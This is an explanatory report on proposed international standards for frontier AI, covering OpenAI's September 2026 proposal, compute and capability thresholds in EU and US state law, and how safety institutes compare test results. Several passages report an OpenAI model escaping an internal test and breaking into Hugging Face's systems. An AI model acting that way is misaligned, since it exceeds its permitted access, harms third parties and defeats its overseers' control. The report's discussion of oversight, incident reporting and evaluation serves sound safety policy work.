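# International technical standards for frontier AI: the problems they address and their effect on market access

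## What a technical standard is and what OpenAI proposed in September 2026

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to measure, test, build or report something. Standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, would describe how to test a model for dangerous abilities, what a developer should report when a model misbehaves, and how to track the use of AI in building the next generation of AI. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have proposed common standards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the fullest recent case for them in a proposal published on 21 September 2026.

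A standard binds a company only when a law, a contract or a buyer requires the company to follow it. Much of the argument over AI standards is about making them binding.

### Standards, laws, licences and company policies

A technical standard for bicycle helmets describes a test in which a tester puts a dummy head inside the helmet, drops it onto an anvil from a set height, and records the shock that reaches the head. The standard also sets the largest shock that counts as a pass. If a parliament forbids shops to sell helmets that fail, that is a law, and it can refer to the standard instead of describing the test again. If a maker needs permission from a government office before selling each new model, that permission is a licence. If a maker decides to scrap any batch in which a sample cracks, that is a company policy, which the maker can change at any time.

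OpenAI has documents of several of these kinds. Its Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for the most serious risks from its models. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of that policy to specific regulatory duties, such as risk assessment and incident response. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents shared standards as a further step, meant to make such practices work across organisations and countries. A week after its September proposal, the company also published guidelines on the safety documentation it thinks developers should complete before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these guidelines as initial and expected to change. They are company policy, so competitors have no duty to follow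 them.

The blurred line between a standard and a licence had already caused trouble in the United States. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, argued that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme for frontier models had become licensing in practice. The government had revoked public access to Fable, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request. The essay's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, could state what a company had to do to get approval. (The author adds that nothing in it is OpenAI's view.) On this account, the country had a licence without a standard, which is arguably worse for developers than a strict standard because they don't know what requirements to meet.

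### From a standard to a decision

A published standard affects a product only after three more steps. First, someone runs the test. Then the developer or an outside body checks whether the product or process meets the standard, which is called conformity assessment. Finally, a government or buyer decides what to do with the result.

Suppose a standard describes how to measure whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. A laboratory runs the test and gets a score. An assessor checks that the laboratory followed the method and, if the standard has a pass mark, that the model met it. A regulator may then allow the model to be sold, or a bank may sign a contract to use it, or either may decide that the result is not relevant to the intended use. Each step can fail separately. The laboratory may run a sound test carelessly and get an unreliable score, or the test may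 accurately measure a danger that doesn't matter for the intended use.

Some standards set no pass mark. They specify a method so that results are comparable, and leave readers to judge them. Business Today quotes OpenAI as hoping that standards will settle what counts as good evidence and also set "agreed-upon baselines" for how rigorous technical safeguards should be. Baselines are much harder to agree on than methods because they involve a view about how much risk is acceptable, and two governments can accept the same test but disagree about what score is too dangerous.

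A government can also settle the last step in advance. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed either the European Union's voluntary AI Code of Practice or a voluntary safety agreement with a federal agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

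Countries can make a similar arrangement with each other, called mutual recognition. One country agrees to accept test results or certificates issued in another, so a helmet maker does not have to pay for the same drop test in every country where it sells.

### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model that qualifies in January may not qualify by December. People disagree about which models qualify. OpenAI would identify them using capability benchmarks, sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models.

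Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can then run and change the model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the usual definition of open source also asks for information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information required. The distinction between open-weight and closed models matters for standards because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard for every user at once, but cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

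The categories "frontier" and "closed" overlap but are not identical. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, the four most capable models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Whether a frontier standard applies to open-weight developers at all could therefore depend on whether it covers the top four models or the top eight.

### Recursive self-improvement

Much of OpenAI's proposal concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defines the extreme case, fully autonomous RSI, as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). OpenAI says that fully autonomous RSI is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

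Lehane reports that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and adds that this is not recursive self-improvement (RSI). Under the broader definition OpenAI used twelve days later, it looks like an early stage of RSI. A drafter would have to settle which definition applies, because a duty that begins "when RSI occurs" would already apply under the broader definition but might not apply for years under the narrower one.

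### The three problems in OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* shortly before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the United Nations Security Council. US and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in developing global technical standards for frontier AI, including RSI, and gave three reasons why countries need them.

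The first is fragmented national rules. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the argument, countries that differ in their evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of an incident will find it harder to compare risks and to respond to threats that cross borders. For example, if one country counts a model's escape from a test environment as an incident and its neighbour counts only harm to the public, nobody can tell from the neighbour's lower total which country has the safer models.

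The next problem is collective action, the difficulty of getting a result that everyone wants when each country acts alone. Caution is a burden, and whoever takes it on may fall behind those who do not. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, describes the same problem among companies. The company recounts pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. It calls the competitive disadvantage "real" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. This is one company's account of its own good behaviour, but the incentive it describes is familiar.

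The last problem is uneven expertise. Only a few countries have frontier AI companies, and Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI is concerned this makes the risks harder to address. A government with no such company and few specialists has to rely on the word of a foreign developer or another government. A common standard alone would help least with this problem, because it would give that government a method and a vocabulary but not the staff or computers to run the tests.

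According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, OpenAI holds that all three problems concern both open and closed models.

### The two requests

OpenAI's first request is for "a mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards". The company would build it on the existing network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, some of them under other names. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the countries OpenAI named: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. The work of setting standards would run through CAISI and national industry bodies. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on an industry body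 of their own, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported; its name is reportedly the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.)

The second request is for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. Constantin gives three areas that these could cover:

- progress relevant to RSI, including how much autonomous research goes on inside an AI company;
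- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover pre-release testing and real-world events. OpenAI also wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

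OpenAI supports its proposal mainly by citing its own failure in July 2026, when one of its models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. OpenAI says the incident was not directly caused by RSI but gives a preview of what RSI could bring. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that the company also thinks shared protocols of the kind it proposes would have helped in handling the case. That seems plausible for the aftermath, when other laboratories and Hugging Face needed to know what had happened, but a reporting protocol would not have prevented the escape.

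### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI set two limits on the proposed standards. First, Constantin quotes it as saying that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each country's government would decide whether and how to write them into law. Second, the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. OpenAI adds that developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics should be consulted.

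The first limit describes the standard as published. It cannot stop a government from later writing the standard into a licensing law, and the sentence about national decisions leaves governments free to do so. OpenAI fairly cites aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. But national aviation authorities also use shared standards as approval requirements when they decide whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers.

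OpenAI has also supported compulsory rules at times. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* recounts that in 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the development of large models. He and two co-founders also proposed an international authority with power to inspect the most advanced systems and restrict their deployment. In July 2026 Altman called for a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), which is a condition on access whatever its legal form. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements less than two weeks before the September proposal. In November the company argued that moving past each successive capability threshold should require demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

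These positions can be compatible, because binding domestic law can refer to a voluntary international standard for measurement. The September clause is best read as describing only one part of that arrangement, since OpenAI does expect some developers to face binding rules.

The second limit is harder to check, because a standard can favour a company without naming it. Heavy documentation takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large laboratory's. OpenAI made this point to California in 2025, when it wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot. C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares* reports that Altman has since written on X that standards should help new companies and open-model companies to compete. Only the text of an actual standard could show whether it meets that aim.

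All of this is OpenAI's own case, and the company has money at stake. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations also play a large part. Companies like OpenAI spend enormous sums on models, cheaper open-weight rivals are catching up, and the companies want to raise money by selling shares to the public. OpenAI would benefit considerably from a standard that slowed those rivals, or from one that made the United States, its home government, the coordinator. The three problems could still be real. More than a thousand employees of large AI companies had signed a petition in July asking the US government to help create an international body to evaluate and oversee AI, according to Exame. But the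 diagnosis and the remedy need to be checked separately, because a company can be right that rules are fragmented and still propose the solution that suits it best.

Anyone who has to draft such a standard, or judge a draft, will have to answer roughly these questions:

1. Which models and which companies does it cover?
2. What would let a government compare a test result from Tokyo with one from London?
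3. Which events count as incidents, and who has to hear about them across a border?
4. How should developers measure the share of AI research that AI does, and when should they slow down?
5. Who writes the standard?
6. How can countries without a frontier laboratory take part in more than name?
7. How does a voluntary document come to decide market access, the legal and practical ability to offer a model to customers in a country?
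8. Does it favour incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier, over new entrants?
9. Can a developer meet it after releasing a model's weights for anyone to change?
10. How much of the original three problems would be left even if the standard worked as intended?

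## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A drafter can identify frontier models by the computation used to train them, by what they can do, or by the size of the company that makes them. Existing laws start from computation, mostly because a developer knows that figure before the model is finished. Evidence from late 2026 indicates that computation is now a worse starting point than when legislators chose it.

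### The lines in current law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for the first stage of training is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold in European law and just below the one in California and New York.

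| Law | Compute line | Revenue line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 operations | none |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | more than $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | more than 10^26 operations | more than $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties |

The European compute threshold is only a presumption, so a developer whose model crosses it may argue that the model is an exception. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9×10^25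 operations is not a frontier model there, however capable it is. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions are out of date, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's legislature first passed a version with a different test, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. That version also covered much cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

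### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is easy to apply. Developers can calculate how much compute a model will use from their own plans, and a start-up that could never afford 10^26 operations knows without any testing that the law doesn't cover it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this case in 2024, after California's governor had questioned whether regulation should be based on computation at all. It accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that some large models would turn out to be harmless, but argued that the threshold was meant to select models for testing, to find out which were dangerous. If the first models above the threshold proved safe, regulators could raise it.

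That argument depended on the most capable language models also being the ones that took the most compute, which had been true until then. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter on the post guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, are still above 10^26, which would be consistent with "most".

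If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the compute threshold is enough. But several duties apply to each model separately. For example, a developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, but not before releasing a model trained with 8×10^25 operations, even if that model is the best on the market.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, calls the omission a mistake. The compute threshold may not be the whole explanation, since the law also defines a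 reportable incident narrowly.

McCandlish added that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently, though he cannot see their figures. The added burden is probably modest because Anthropic sells in Europe, where the threshold is already 10^25.

McCandlish's disclosure also shows a problem with enforcement. Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and he says outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. A regulator estimating from outside may therefore get the figure wrong, and would need access to the developer's records to find a model the developer had failed to declare.

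### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today:

- After one year it takes 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7×10^25. A model with the ability is now well below California's line but still above Europe's.
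- After two years it takes 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8×10^24, and the model is below both.

It crosses the European threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would cross after about 25 months, so even a large error in the estimate gives the drafter less than an extra year.

The change in cost is just as large. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round numbers, for illustration), then 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 2.8×10^24 cost about $4 million. A small company may be able to spend $4 million on a training run.

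The sixfold figure describes general performance on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly. Leading laboratories also keep many of their methods secret, so a small developer may get the improvement late. But the pace may be rising. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was measuring capability, which also depends on how much compute the company has, so the finding doesn't translate directly into a new efficiency rate.

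A standard could account for the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given ability by dividing its compute threshold by six every year. It would then keep covering models of the same ability, but each cut would also bring in more developers, including some whose models are weak because they use compute inefficiently. A fixed threshold already has this problem to some extent, since it can cover a company that uses 1.1×10^26 operations to match last year's models but not a more efficient rival with a better model.

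### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss to decide when laboratories should slow down. Pretraining loss, an intermediate measure between compute and capability, is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers it much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Drafters could also use it to decide which companies a standard covers.

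The trouble is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn among other things to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

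| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A standard that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, which were more capable. Kaplan also expects developers to game this measure once something depends on it, for instance by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. A compute threshold like SB 53's handles this better because it counts the operations used in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

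### Capability lines

If the concern is what models can do, measuring that directly seems natural. OpenAI wants national rules based on capability, and its own policies already work this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none yet for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation. The second tier for cyber offence covers models that give small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". The company runs quick tests that stand in for the real danger, adds evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators where needed, then makes an overall judgement.

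A company can use terms like "reasonably hardened" and "substantial" in its own policy, but a legal definition has to give the same answer whoever applies it, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether these terms apply. If a score replaces them, someone has to choose the benchmark, and that choice determines who is covered. On Anthropic's index, a threshold of 140 would include o1 and exclude GPT-4.5, but a test of hacking alone might rank GPT-4.5 above o1.

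The index does not depend on any single test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, on a common scale. It can therefore compare two models that took different tests, roughly as an examiner can compare students who sat different but overlapping exams. This helps when old benchmarks become too easy. But the index measures general ability, and a small model built for biology could get a mediocre score and still be dangerous.

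Another weakness of capability lines is that nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. A developer can apply a compute line on the first day of training, so safeguards can start then. With a capability line, the duties start after the test result, which may be too late, because the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face case broke out during an internal test. Capability lines also impose costs on the wrong developers, because a small developer with a harmless model has to pay for tests to show that the standard doesn't apply to it.

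Tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may later bring out abilities that the first test missed. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. If a standard adopted this rule, fewer dangerous models would be identified too late, but more harmless ones would be covered by mistake. Start-ups would also have to prove that their models had not crossed the threshold.

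### Revenue and the exemption for small developers

Revenue is the easiest criterion to check, since companies already keep accounts, but it does not show what a model can do. A revenue threshold alone would cover a supermarket chain that trains a modest model for customer service and miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. SB 53 excludes the supermarket by also requiring a compute threshold. It counts affiliates' revenue too, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its training into a subsidiary. The laboratory has lighter duties until the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million.

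Under SB 53, a frontier developer of any size must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally. The exemption for smaller developers therefore covers the more expensive paperwork, which is defensible. Developers that train models only below 10^26 operations have none of these duties, whatever their revenue.

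Mistakes about which models and companies are covered will matter more if the duties that come with coverage grow. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report in November recommended continuous checks on major developers by licensed outside organisations and a power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) list the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

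### A handful of laboratories

Lehane wants frontier requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems" and to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for a federal law, would likewise have CAISI evaluate only the most capable models before release. It would add periodic outside assessments for developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it gives no numbers, so it is hard to say which developers would be covered.

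This is a reasonable description of late 2026. The most capable models do come from a few rich companies, and rules that covered hundreds of developers would spread the few competent evaluators very thin. The objection concerns later years. Lehane himself writes that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. The computing power to build them exists outside the big laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although it thinks their share may grow.

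"Frontier" is a relative term, but the danger a model poses doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. Suppose that in 2026 OpenAI would want an outside assessment only of models that reach a certain level of hacking ability. In 2028 a company with thirty employees reaches the same level for a few million dollars. The frontier has moved far ahead by then, so a rule that covers only the handful of leading companies would exempt a model it would have covered two years earlier. Society may have better defences by 2028, which would justify some relaxation, but someone would have to check that rather than assume it from the model's rank.

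A drafter can meet most of this objection by using the measures in sequence. A low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 floating-point operations and reviewed every year, would determine which developers have to run a short, inexpensive set of tests for specific dangers. Developers of any size whose models reached a fixed level of ability on those tests would have security and incident reporting duties. Revenue would determine only which developers must also pay for annual audits and long public reports. A body with the Commission's power to designate models could add those that fall below the compute threshold, such as a distilled model that acquires its abilities with little training compute.

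This would cost more to run than California's law because somebody has to write the short tests, keep them secret enough that developers cannot train for them, and replace them when they become too easy. A small company with a dangerous model would also face duties it may struggle to afford, and in that case the government should arguably pay for the testing.

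## Making test results comparable between countries

A test for a dangerous ability is of little use to two governments if the same model passes it in London and fails it in Singapore. OpenAI argues that countries testing in different ways will get results they cannot compare. Government institutes have tried this out, and their first attempt went roughly as OpenAI predicts.

### One model, three scores

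In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to study the testing process, so it accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how long the reasoning could be. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

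A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The F1 scores below measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Institute | How it asked | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | no examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
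| US | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

This time the model scored higher in the US test because the US team had chosen to spend longer on its prompt. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the other two countries.

The three institutes reconciled their maths scores through weekly meetings and shared logs, without a formal standard. But they were on good terms, and anyone can download and rerun Llama. A written method matters more when the developer controls access to the model, or when one government wants to rely on another's result without seeing the logs.

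### What two laboratories have to agree on

In July 2026 the same network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts can vary between models if the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

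Most of what a drafter would want two laboratories to fix, or at least to write down, is in that guidance:

- The model version and the provider. Companies that serve the same model may compress it to save money or accept only shorter inputs, and its abilities can differ noticeably as a result.
- Whether safeguards were on. With safeguards on, a test shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. With them off, it is closer to showing what someone who stole the model could get.
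- The tools the model could use, such as a command line or a web browser.
- The number of attempts at each task, and how the evaluator combined them into a score.
- The token budget, meaning how much text the model could produce, including its reasoning, before the test stopped.
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often a human checked the grading.
- The statistical uncertainty.

Evaluators also need to report their results in a common form. The guidance recommends that they keep full logs, the code version and every setting, because others can't reproduce a result from the average alone. It also recommends that they tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Using the same questions for both inflates the score, and the guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

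### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts can change a result more than almost anything else on the list. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a test network, in 10% of single attempts. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One institute could therefore report 10% and another 65%, both accurately. If the standard sets the danger threshold at 50%, the model would be below it in one country and above it in the other.

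Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone trying to open a stolen file can let the model keep trying, so even 65% understates the chance of success. An intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm gets only one attempt, so the single-attempt success rate applies.

Converting a single-attempt success rate into the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts requires the results for each task as well as the number of attempts, because a model's chance of success can differ between tasks. Suppose two models both have an average single-attempt success rate of 10% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first has a 10% chance on every task, so it will solve about 65 of them at least once if it gets ten attempts at each. The second always solves ten tasks and never solves the other ninety, so it will solve ten however many attempts it gets.

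Ten attempts are also too few to rule an ability out. With the model above, an institute that runs ten attempts will see no successes about a third of the time, and may report that the model can't do the task. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 attempts without a success (0.99^300 is about 5%), which could be expensive for a long task.

### Who grades the answers

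The multilingual part of the network's second joint exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold in different languages, how helpful their refusals are, and whether a model can reliably grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Another model graded the answers first, and then human graders in the participating institutes graded them too.

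The grading model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Usually the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the grading model accepted it. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the humans judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, while the grading model flagged only 41. For the same answers, an institute that relied on automatic grading would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, and one that used human graders about 20%. The gap in safety between English and other languages was at most about 10 to 15%, so a difference in grading can be as large as the gap being measured.

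Human graders are inconsistent too. Korean reviewers often disagreed about borderline answers, and one reached a different view on a second reading. The right answer can also depend on national law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A common grading guide can't remove such legal differences, but they matter less for the gravest risks, such as attacks on power grids, which no country permits.

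### Tests of agents

Some tests need very little judgement from a grader. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent (a model that acts by itself, using software tools) has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, so the grader only has to check whether it found the string. The third joint exercise, in July 2025, used 119 such tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models ten attempts at each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

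Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python from the command line. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes. A standard therefore doesn't have to specify every setting exactly. But the models tested were fairly weak, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide what a stronger model can do. The number of attempts did matter. On Intercode, the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others.

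Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also made one of the models perform worse. That model is E in the statistical analysis but F in the list of key findings. An evaluator who read only the key findings would adjust the wrong model, which is a fairly good reason to publish the underlying results with the summary.

Singapore led another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of personal information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. For a score of 46% on 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so differences of three or four points are too small to rank languages or countries by. Grading was harder than in the earlier exercise. The better of the two grading models disagreed with humans on 15 to 36% of tasks,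 depending on the language.

The United States, which OpenAI wants to lead this work, did not take part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercises after that one. The most recent shared evidence on comparability therefore dates from mid-2025 and comes from tests of models much weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

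### From a score to a level of danger

Two countries with identical scores still have to decide how much danger the score represents, and company policies give them little shared basis for deciding. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk-management standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

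The standards ask an organisation to judge a risk by how likely it is and how bad it would be. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI companies mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do and describe them in words, often as a scenario to avoid. They rarely explain how a test score translates into a likelihood of harm, or how they combine the results of several tests. Companies also define thresholds for the same danger differently. Even within one company, it is unclear whether a given tier represents the same level of risk for biological weapons as for hacking.

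The company frameworks are ahead in other respects. Several use quick tests that trigger deeper ones, and some include outside testing and channels for reporting incidents, which the general standards mostly lack. The standards are also abstract, and ISO reviews them only about every five years. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the frameworks with the standards and tying every threshold explicitly to severity and likelihood.

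Requiring companies to state the likelihood of a catastrophe would make their reasoning easier to check. But aviation bases its number on decades of flight records, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Companies would have to give their best guess, and two careful companies could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8 and the Appia Foundation

Singapore has proposed the most relevant formal standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026 at a meeting of ISO's AI committee, with experts from more than 35 countries, including China, which is not in the network of institutes. The standard would cover systems that take in and produce text. According to the proposal published by BSI, Britain's standards body, as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the standard would set out how to run benchmarks and red teaming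 (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and how to interpret and document the results.

The proposal lists comparable results among its aims, but it also rules out setting specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. The two institutes in the example above could both follow such a standard and still report 10% and 65%. The standard would help them only if its final text required each to state how many attempts it had made. It is also limited to text systems, so it would probably not cover a test like the one OpenAI's model escaped from in July, where the danger lay in what the model did to other computers.

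The project started in September 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as under development, with a draft from the working group, so publication is some way off.

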